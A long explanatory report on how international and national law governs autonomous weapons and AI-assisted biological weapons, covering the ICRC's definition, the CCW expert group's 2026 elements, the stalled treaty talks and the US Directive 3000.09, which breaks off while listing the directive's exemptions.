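# Laws to restrict military AI and AI-enabled biological weapons, and why a race paid for by technology firms is hard to regulate

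## What is being regulated, and which laws already apply?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence for many tasks, from translating intercepted calls to scheduling engine repairs, and most of these need no law of their own. Governments have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's approval, and on AI models that can help people make biological weapons, either by explaining the science or by designing the biological material. International law already covers much of this, although it was written without AI in mind, but Europe's new general laws on AI exclude military uses.

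### Which weapons count as autonomous

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. This definition follows the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). After a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure heat, shape, movement or radar signals, and software compares the readings with a stored "target profile", a general description such as the outline and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. If they match, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it therefore cannot know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

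The definition depends on how a weapon functions, whether or not it uses AI, so it covers landmines. It excludes drones that only navigate by themselves, and remotely flown drones as long as a pilot watches the video, picks the target and releases the bomb. The ICRC also leaves out decision-support systems, which are computer tools that analyse information and recommend targets or courses of action to people, who then decide.

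Automatic missile defences clearly meet the definition. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on warships, can find an incoming missile, track it and open fire without anyone pressing a trigger. It needs to do this because a missile skimming the sea leaves the crew only seconds to react. The crew decides when to put the gun into automatic mode and can stop it. This is close to normal practice. According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars or warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time. Mines are the major exception to this pattern.

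Drones that guide themselves through the last seconds of an attack are harder to classify. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link just as a drone dives. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells a module called TFL-1 for this problem. The pilot flies the drone and locks onto a target on the video feed, and the module holds the course over the last few hundred metres. A person has chosen the target, and the ICRC says that "locking on" to a pre-defined target does not by itself make a weapon autonomous. But if such software lost a vehicle in smoke and locked onto a similar one beside it, the software would have selected the target, and someone watching from outside could hardly tell the difference.

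Lavender, which the Israeli army has used in Gaza, is a decision-support system, since it does not fire weapons itself. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that the software rated Gaza residents by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and at one point marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspects. Officers then approved the names. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each, mostly to check that the target was a man. The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a person approved every target but may have added very little, which is a problem for any rule that requires only human involvement.

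It is hard to establish how far armed forces have already gone beyond systems like these. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, described the AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza as still under remote human control. Yet in 2021 a UN panel of experts on Libya had reported on munitions that could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". In *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, Article 36 took this passage as a clear sign that weapons in urgent need of regulation were coming into use. The panel described what makers or users had programmed the munitions to do, but did not establish that any of them had picked out and killed a person on its own. The Turkish broadcaster A News says more generally that public information does not always show how much a human had to do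 with a given attack.

### How AI bears on biological weapons

Two kinds of software matter here, and Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, argued in 2023 that they carry different risks. General chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which their developers train on enormous amounts of text, including scientific papers. These chatbots can explain, plan and answer follow-up questions, so a user with little training might get the sort of advice that otherwise comes from an experienced colleague.

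A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data that predicts or designs proteins or genetic sequences. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Evo 2, from the Arc Institute in California, was trained on the genomes of a wide range of organisms and can generate new DNA sequences. Sandbrink worried that chatbots might make existing dangers accessible to more people, but his main concern about design tools was that they could help already capable people make something worse than what exists in nature.

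Someone using either kind of software still has to obtain the physical material and get it to work in a laboratory, and researchers disagree about how much the software helps with that. The two kinds overlap more than they did in 2023, because a chatbot can now operate a design tool for its user. People who design vaccines and enzymes use the same models, so a ban would affect them too.

### The rules of armed conflict

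International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all other weapons. The member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons, reaffirmed this in 2019. The main rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined that protocol, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regards its rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty.

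Distinction means that fighters may attack combatants and military objectives but must spare civilians, civilian objects, and enemy fighters who are wounded, sick or surrendering. The ICRC bases much of its case about autonomous weapons on this rule. A warship is a military objective by its nature and will still be one an hour after someone activates the weapon. But a school becomes a military objective only in particular circumstances, such as while troops are firing from it, and a soldier gains protection by surrendering. Stored target profiles are poorly suited to such changes. The ICRC concludes that using autonomous weapons against people is "difficult if not impossible" to reconcile with distinction.

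Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause harm to civilians that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A commander has no formula for weighing harm against advantage and must judge each attack at a particular time. A weapon that strikes hours later may do so in circumstances the commander could only guess at.

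The duty to take precautions falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves to be protected or the harm would be excessive. An operator can cancel or suspend an attack by a Phalanx, but once a munition with no link to its operator has been launched, the operator can't call it off.

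Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, which determines when its legality must be assessed. The ICRC says it begins at activation, because that is the last moment when a person can make the judgements the law requires. The commander must then be satisfied in advance that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. A commander could probably give that assurance for a weapon that watches an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but nobody could honestly give it for one that roams a city for a day. On the rival view, the attack begins only when a sensor reading triggers the strike, so the legal assessment would fall at a moment when no person is there to make it.

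Customary law prohibits a weapon, however carefully it is used, if it cannot be directed at a specific military objective or if its effects cannot be limited as the law requires. The ICRC says this covers any autonomous weapon whose output its user cannot understand, predict or explain, and compares using one to firing blind. It is particularly concerned about weapons whose functioning can change after activation through machine learning, which it says would "likely" be indiscriminate by nature, and about swarms whose collective behaviour the user can predict only in terms of probability.

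That hedge matters because the ICRC's paper is an interpretation of the law by an organisation that wants a new treaty. Governments that see no need for one say the same body of law is an adequate framework. The ICRC also asks for an express ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which suggests that existing law does not plainly contain one. There is more agreement on responsibility. The CCW's expert group has affirmed that human judgement is essential to using these weapons in compliance with international law. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told NPR in an interview that KPBS carried in *Killer robots* (2026) that the commander stays accountable because no one can hold a machine accountable for breaking the law.

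Article 36 of Additional Protocol I also requires states to review weapons before they are used. Each member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States carries out such reviews under its own policy. These reviews are weakened because each state judges its own weapons and need not publish the result. Autonomous weapons are also technically harder to review, because reviewers may be unable to predict or explain what an opaque system will do, and a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did when they examined it.

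### How the CCW adds rules for particular weapons

States adopted the CCW in 1980 to prohibit or restrict conventional weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The prohibitions and restrictions are in five separate protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A state chooses which protocols to accept, but must accept at least two when it joins. States could therefore set specific limits on autonomous weapons in a sixth protocol without reopening the others.

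A new CCW protocol needs consensus, so one determined government can hold it up. States agreed by consensus in 1995 to ban blinding lasers, before armies had used them widely. They could not agree on a full ban on anti-personnel landmines, so the governments that wanted one negotiated the Ottawa Convention outside the CCW. There is no protocol on autonomous weapons so far. In November 2026 a conference gave the expert group two more years and left open whether any result will be binding. No treaty limits autonomous weapons as a class, but the rules on attacks and on indiscriminate weapons already apply to them, so KPBS went too far in reporting that they "will remain unregulated" for at least those two years.

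### A ban on biological weapons, defined by purpose

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) restricts the steps that come before use. It opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force on 26 March 1975, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Under Article I, as reprinted by the US National Academies, member states undertake never to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins of kinds and in amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article also bans any weapon, equipment or delivery system made for using these agents and toxins in war or for another hostile purpose.

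The treaty contains no list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may hold a small quantity of a dangerous agent to test a vaccine, but a state that grew the same agent for an attack would be in breach. Because there is no list to update and the ban covers agents and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", it applies to a toxin designed with AI without any change to the text.

The drawback is that purpose is hard to see from outside, and the BWC has no inspectors. The treaty's wording also doesn't fit AI models well. A biological design tool is not an agent or a toxin, and it is not designed to deliver one. A state that used such a tool to develop a weapon would break the treaty, but on a plain reading, a company that publishes the tool for research does not.

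The BWC binds states, but much of the present worry about AI concerns individuals and small groups. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* deals with them indirectly. It requires every state not to support non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to adopt and enforce laws that prohibit such actors from making or acquiring these weapons, and to keep domestic controls against the weapons' spread. As the Arms Control Association explains in *UN Security Council Resolution 1540 At a Glance*, the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so these obligations are legally binding on all states, including those outside the BWC.

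The resolution lets each government decide the content of its laws. Its controls cover "related materials", which include technology as well as substances, but only items already covered by an international arrangement or a national control list. A government could control a biological design tool this way, but the resolution does not require it to.

### What the general AI laws leave out

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the broadest of the new laws on AI. It places duties on the makers of general-purpose models that bear on biological misuse. For military AI, the decisive provision is Article 2(3). Under the European Union's current text of *Article 2 Scope*, the Act "does not apply to AI systems where and in so far they are" used, deployed or sold "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless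 of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it covers private contractors as well as armies. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, changed other paragraphs of Article 2 but not Article 2(3).

The word "exclusively" matters for firms that sell to both civilian and military customers. According to Recital 24 in the Act's preamble, which explains the exclusion (European Union, 2024), a system that a company markets for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, although armed forces remain free to use it for military ends. The Act does not cover an army's military use of a civilian product, but it does apply to a military system that someone later uses for policing or humanitarian work.

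The recital also gives two reasons. National security is the sole responsibility of the member states, and public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military uses of AI. This is a sound enough argument about who has the power to legislate, but in practice it leaves autonomous weapons to humanitarian law and the CCW, where governments have yet to agree on specific limits.

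In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own treaty on AI for signature by states in and outside Europe (Council of Europe, 2024). Article 3(4) reads: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The European Commission (2025) traces this exclusion to the organisation's founding Statute, so the drafters had little choice. By contrast, under Article 3(2) a party to the treaty "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law, including human rights law, and democratic institutions. A government may therefore choose to apply the treaty to its intelligence services. Article 16 obliges parties to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban, but because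 of Article 3(4) that duty does not extend to weapons.

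## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons say, and why is there none?

Since the general laws on AI exclude weapons, governments that want specific limits on autonomous weapons must negotiate them with one another. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's expert group, which is open to all 128 member states, adopted a set of "elements of an instrument". These provisions are not binding and could go into either a treaty or voluntary guidelines. They are still the best guide to what a treaty that included the United States and Russia might look like, although a government may accept wording in a report that it would refuse in a treaty.

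### What the expert group agreed

From 2024, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, assembled the elements in a draft known as the rolling text. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), already had the structure of a treaty ("GGE on LAWS" is the UN's abbreviation for the expert group). Governments kept revising the draft until the last evening, and the late revisions mostly removed text.

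The draft characterises an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". A weapon still counts if a person sets the parameters of the target, or if it only damages objects. One of the official definitions that Sari (2026) compares covers weapons that "select and engage" targets, while the chair's formula also requires identification. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a January meeting feared this extra condition would leave weapons outside the rules.

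Other delegations wanted to characterise the weapons by the purpose of their design or their primary function. According to an unofficial, machine-made United Nations transcript of the last day, In den Bosch put on record that the group had not accepted this, and that what matters is what a system "is capable of doing". A drone with an autonomous mode is therefore covered even if its maker sells it mainly for reconnaissance. By his account, a weapon appears to fall outside the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out an attack have themselves picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. It falls inside if they name only a category of target and the system decides which objects in that category to strike.

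Nearly all of the draft's prohibitions already apply to weapons in general under international humanitarian law. The draft would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate or cannot otherwise comply with that law. It would also forbid directing an autonomous weapon at civilians, or using one whose effects in an attack cannot be "anticipated and limited" as the law requires.

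One paragraph also dealt with supply. States were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, except for the few they needed for training and for developing countermeasures. In den Bosch took the exception from the treaty on cluster munitions. Acheson reported that critics objected because he had left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties. On 3 September he dropped the paragraph. In the transcript published as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty to some delegations, while "should" might have weakened existing duties. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion. It was a loss because the paragraph was the main one on who may make or sell these weapons.

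The most practical provisions concern human judgement and control. The GGE on LAWS draft asks states to ensure it in several ways:

- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- Commanders restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks the weapon can make by itself.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including through machine learning.
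- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.

Separate provisions ask for legal reviews, realistic testing, training, and internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, urged delegates on 1 September to keep these measures and to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" (*Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2026). Its request on wording seems to have failed, since on the last day Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". Türkiye added that the phrase did not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. The United States had long resisted fixed formulas such as "meaningful human control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, an article from the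 Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy. *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, confirms that Washington sought flexibility on human judgement in this text too.

The final version kept the characterisation, the need for human judgement and control, and restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with the law. Human Rights Watch reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that Russia, the United States and others had all references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability removed. They also narrowed the text's scope from all international law, including human rights law, to humanitarian law. The only part of the predictability provisions that remains is a requirement that people can understand a weapon's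 use and expected effects. In den Bosch nevertheless called the result "monumental" when he presented it a week later. Austria's delegate said that it "remained quite below our expectations" and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. Both statements come from the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which covers a preparatory meeting for the November conference.

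### What the ICRC would add

The ICRC also follows the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons outright and restricts the rest. The expert group's elements use the same two tiers, but their bans mostly depend on whether a weapon can be used lawfully, while the ICRC wants bans that apply regardless of the circumstances.

In a working paper for the September session, the ICRC (2026) advised governments to keep everything in the draft and to add two rules in a treaty. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly". The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a lorry that is a military objective only while it carries ammunition. The ICRC also wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons.

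These rules would be simpler to apply, because nobody would have to decide whether a machine had correctly recognised a surrender or a wounded soldier. But they would also forbid some attacks that existing law may allow. For example, an army that believed its software could reliably tell fighters from civilians on an otherwise empty battlefield would have to stop using it.

### One drone under both sets of rules

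Suppose a commander sends a drone to a marked area with orders to spend the next two hours attacking anything that looks like an armoured vehicle. The drone has no radio link once it arrives. On the chair's reading, it is an autonomous weapon because the commander has named a category and the software chooses the vehicles. The drone would probably fall outside the characterisation if the commander had identified a particular column of tanks and sent the drone to attack it.

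Whether the expert group's elements would allow the attack depends on what else is in the area. On a stretch of front where the only vehicles belong to the enemy, the commander could reasonably anticipate the effects. A town might contain armoured ambulances, peacekeepers' vehicles, or a tank whose crew is trying to surrender, and software that matches outlines could mistake any of them for a lawful target. The elements would prohibit the attack there if the commander could not limit its effects to lawful targets.

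The order sets an area and a duration, as the December draft requires, but it sets no limit on the number of attacks. The draft contains no figures, so each state would judge for itself whether two hours is short enough. A road that is empty at noon may be full of departing families an hour later. The draft accepts self-destruction or self-deactivation as an alternative to a command from the operator. A drone that disabled itself after two hours might therefore comply, although nobody could call it off before then.

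For this order, the ICRC's rules would have much the same result. The drone's target is a vehicle, so the ban on targeting people would not apply, even though an attack could kill the crew. A tank is military by nature, but "anything that looks like an armoured vehicle" is too broad, since it might include an ambulance or a bank's armoured van. The commander would need a target profile limited to types of military vehicle, and would still have to keep the drone away from places where it might hit something else.

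The two approaches diverge when the commander's order changes. If the drone is told to look for lorries carrying ammunition, the ICRC's rules would forbid it, while the December draft could allow it, because it restricts autonomous weapons to "military objects" without adding "by nature". If the target is anyone carrying a rifle, the ICRC's rules would ban the weapon wherever the commander sent it, but under the expert group's elements a government could still argue that its software was good enough to comply with the law. This second case accounts for most of the practical difference between the two approaches, and under a treaty that copied the agreed elements, each government's lawyers would decide it.

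### The arguments for a treaty, and the replies

Supporters of a treaty point out that the person who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit. Opponents can answer that war has always involved such uncertainty, since shells scatter too, and that testing will reduce it. But gunners know roughly how shells scatter, while image-recognition software can fail abruptly on images unlike its training data, and an enemy has a strong incentive to cause such failures, for instance by disguising vehicles. This is a good argument for limiting how long and where an autonomous weapon may operate and what types of target it may attack. It does not by itself justify banning a weapon that has performed predictably in the conditions where its owner means to use it.

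The argument about accountability concerns who can be held responsible after a mistake. The UN human rights office raised it before the November conference, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Criminal law generally asks what a person intended or knew, and a commander whose drone strikes an ambulance may not have intended to hit it. The designer and the manufacturer may be even harder to convict. Defenders of existing law reply that the commander remains responsible for the decision to launch and that the state must answer for its armed forces. The ICRC agrees about the commander, which weakens any claim that nobody would be responsible. A treaty could still help to produce evidence. The December draft would have required states to have effective procedures for investigating and reporting incidents, but in September In den Bosch cut the paragraph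 to its essentials to avoid "interfering in internal matters".

Georgia Hinds of the ICRC makes a different objection, that an algorithm should not decide who lives and who dies. She told NPR, in an interview carried by KPBS, that this is "not something that you can fix with better technology". Her objection is about the decision to attack. A person who fires a shell from 20 kilometres away has at least had to judge that these people may be killed, even if killing them this way arguably shows them no more respect than using an autonomous weapon would. Readers who find this persuasive will want the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, however accurate those weapons turn out to be, while readers who think that only the number of wrongful deaths matters will not. The expert group could not resolve this disagreement, and its final text does not mention ethics.

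Campaigners also fear that autonomous weapons will spread. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build some of them, unlike nuclear weapons. The UN human rights office has given a similar warning about armed groups. A treaty could oblige states to control exports of finished weapons and to prosecute people who supply them, though such groups will not sign it and many of the parts are ordinary electronics. Armenia asked in September for language on transfers. Without the supply paragraph, the agreed elements do little to address this danger.

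A treaty would also not restrict most of the drones now killing civilians, because people still control them remotely. KPBS reports, citing the UN, that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year.

### The arguments against, and the replies

Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that humanitarian law already applies fully and that it saw no "convincing arguments" for further restrictions or bans. It accepted that human control matters, though it said each state should choose the form. The United States also prefers national guidelines. But existing law differs between states, which weakens this position. Türkiye, for example, has not joined Additional Protocol I, which has detailed rules on attacks. When it accepted the expert group's elements, it recorded that "must" in the text refers only to duties a state already has. It also declined to acknowledge that the passages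 using "must" express settled customary law. Austria argued at the preparatory meeting for legal clarity, to avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", of which Türkiye's is a good example.

Some governments also argue that autonomy could make war less cruel. Russia said that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce harm, though it gave no figures. This is plausible, since software does not panic or take revenge, and an unmanned weapon can hold its fire because it has no crew to protect. But a precise weapon can still choose the wrong target. The two-tier approach would also still allow armies to use accurate autonomous weapons against tanks or incoming missiles, and a government could demonstrate any real benefits in the tests and legal reviews that the elements already call for. The argument is stronger against the ICRC's ban on targeting people, which would apply even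 to a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

The remaining objection is that rivals would ignore the treaty and gain an advantage over countries that kept it. It is hard to tell from outside whether a person or software chose a target, so cheating might go unnoticed, and countries have a mixed record of complying with past weapons treaties. How much a country would lose depends on the rule. A state that obeys humanitarian law already has to foresee and limit the effects of its attacks, whatever its enemy does, so it would give up little by accepting the expert group's prohibitions. It could lose a lot from time limits and a ban on targeting people in a war where jamming cuts off its remotely flown drones. Ukraine is fighting such a war, yet it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження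 автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on The Guardian's. One country's position does not refute the objection, but it shows that a government facing a ruthless enemy may still be open to rules.

### Thirteen years of talks

CCW members agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that they held informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016 and then set up the expert group. The group began work in 2017 and in 2019 adopted eleven guiding principles, including that people cannot hand over to machines their responsibility for obeying the law. States did not tell the group to formulate elements of an instrument until 2023, and even then "without prejudging its nature", meaning without deciding whether it would be binding. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings on the task over the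 next three years.

Support for negotiations grew quickly towards the end. In September 2025 Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project allied with the campaign for a treaty. A year later Human Rights Watch counted 76 such countries, including a majority (70) of the CCW's 128 members.

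Support has been much wider in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution. In December 2023, 152 states voted for its first resolution on autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57 of December 2025 called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiations". The draft had won 156 votes in the First Committee, which deals with disarmament, and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) read it as a call for the CCW to act. In October 2026, 163 states backed a committee resolution to negotiate an instrument, the ICRC said in a statement carried by Anews. None of these resolutions binds the CCW. Voting for one also commits a state to much less than a treaty would, which helps explain why far fewer than 163 states had said they were ready to begin negotiations in Geneva.

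### The Review Conference of November 2026

CCW members hold a Review Conference every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. The expert group had recommended that it endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reported that Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a legally binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules fairly soon. Amnesty International, Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch had asked for a one-year mandate, according to Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). The ICRC also wanted states to negotiate in 2027, and Pope Leo and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported its appeal.

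Russia had promised in September to make "the necessary constructive contribution", but on the first day of the conference it delayed the start by objecting to the agenda. The United States then offered five years of discussion on non-binding guidelines, which one delegate described to NPR as "kicking the can down the road". Israel also opposed the seven countries' approach. According to the Guardian, as cited by LB.ua, Russia dragged out the talks to prevent stricter limits. Even without Russia's more visible obstruction, a binding mandate would have failed because the United States would not accept one either.

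On 21 November, the delegates gave the expert group two more years, until 2028, to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

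Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. She also admitted that it fell short of Guterres's goal of concluding a treaty by the end of 2026. The mandate goes further than the one from 2023, since the group must now develop an instrument and advise on its legal status. But Austria had warned in September that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues", and the governments that oppose binding rules have given up nothing, since they can still reject a binding protocol in 2028.

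### How consensus becomes a veto

Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects to a proposal, and it passes if nobody does. A state that dislikes a proposal can let it pass by staying silent. If one state objects, the proposal fails even if the other 127 support it.

This applies to every step as well as to the final result. A government can contest the agenda, then the mandate, then a single word in the text. Each dispute takes time, and as the deadline approaches, the governments that most want an agreement have to choose between a weaker text and none. On 3 September, Switzerland told the other delegations that the revised draft was already a "minimum substantive basis" for moving forward. The United States, Russia and others obtained further cuts anyway, and Switzerland let the report pass.

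A government has a reason to block a protocol it could decline to join, because treaties also affect countries that stay out of them. If most countries agreed that autonomous weapons must not target people, an army that used them would face criticism from allies, and its suppliers might find it harder to get parts or investment. Over time, courts might come to treat the rule as customary law.

States that want stronger rules can also use the veto. In 2011 the United States supported a CCW protocol that would have restricted cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, without banning them all. Some fifty governments objected, many of them already members of a stricter treaty, and the protocol failed. The seven countries and their supporters could do the same in 2028 if the expert group produced guidelines so weak that adopting them would look like approval of autonomous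 weapons. They would then need another forum to negotiate stronger rules.

### Could willing states negotiate elsewhere?

They have done so twice. In May 1996 CCW members agreed only to tighten their rules on landmines. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines. The governments settled the text in Oslo under rules that let them decide by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and withdrew when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed.

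The treaty on cluster munitions came about in a similar way. In November 2006, a CCW Review Conference failed to agree to negotiate a ban, and Norway started separate talks a few months later. In May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty in Dublin. States can also take a blocked treaty to the UN General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, its supporters did this, and the Assembly adopted the treaty within days by 154 votes to 3.

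There are enough willing states to try this with autonomous weapons. A treaty negotiated by vote could include the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people, which has little chance in the CCW while Russia and the United States can object. It could also restore the supply paragraph that the expert group dropped. Its supporters could start from the agreed characterisation, which the United States and Russia have accepted at least for the purposes of a report.

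The precedents are weaker in other ways. A government can count and destroy mines and cluster munitions, but autonomy is a function that an army could add to an existing drone by changing its software. Campaigners against mines could also point to thousands of people who had lost limbs, whereas the worst effects of autonomous weapons are still mostly predicted. The United States, Russia and China never joined either treaty. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which is not bound by it.

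Some of the governments whose membership would matter most also want to keep the talks in the CCW. The United Kingdom called it "uniquely suited" to the subject in September, and China asked for a mandate reached through consensus. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would therefore probably begin with several dozen states, few of them leading makers of autonomous weapons. For some years it would do little to restrain the armies most likely to use the weapons, though it could influence their allies and suppliers.

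Supporters of negotiating outside the CCW may gain more by threatening to leave before 2028 than by leaving at once. Russia told the preparatory meeting that discussing autonomous weapons in any other forum would be "counterproductive". It therefore has a reason to keep the CCW talks alive, which gives the seven countries some leverage if the others believe they would leave.

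## What rules have armed forces set for themselves?

While the talks in Geneva continue, most rules specific to autonomous weapons are those that armed forces set for themselves. The most detailed public example is Directive 3000.09 from the US Department of Defense, which the government has called the Department of War since September 2025. The department first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest published version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Every part of the department must follow it, but it is an internal policy that the department's leaders can change without a vote in Congress.

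### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The directive's central rule is that designers must build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised both versions for leaving the meaning of "appropriate" unclear. The United States had told the CCW's expert group in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the circumstances, and that a person need not control every attack by hand. On this reading, a commander can exercise judgement by deciding where, when and why to release a weapon that then finds its own targets.

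The directive therefore doesn't require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who initiates or approves each attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, made this point about the 2012 version, and it is also true of the 2023 text.

The rule still requires tests to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop the attack or get further input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls, see its status, and switch functions on and off.

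The directive makes much the same distinction as the chair did in Geneva, and calls a weapon semi-autonomous if a person has selected its specific targets. A homing missile that locks on after launch also counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that it will detect only the chosen targets. Its classification therefore depends partly on how the crew uses it, which inspecting the hardware would not reveal.

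The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It would probably exclude a decision-support system like Lavender as a non-weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

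### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice. The first review comes before a programme enters formal development and moves from reducing technical risk to engineering a weapon. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking officer, must all approve. The second review comes before the armed forces field the weapon, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group that includes lawyers and testing specialists advises the officials.

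At the first review, the officials look at the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal assessment. They check, for example, whether the weapon's targeting method accounts for risks to people and objects it should not hit. By the second review, the programme must have shown that operators can exercise the required judgement and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The programme also needs a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data, use and surroundings.

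A weapon must go through both reviews again if new software, targets, missions or operating conditions make it substantially different from the version the officials approved. This rule is sensible because an update can change what a weapon does without changing how it looks.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior reviews, though not from ordinary testing and legal review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected.
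- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or mass attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire only at objects.
- Weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, under the same two conditions.
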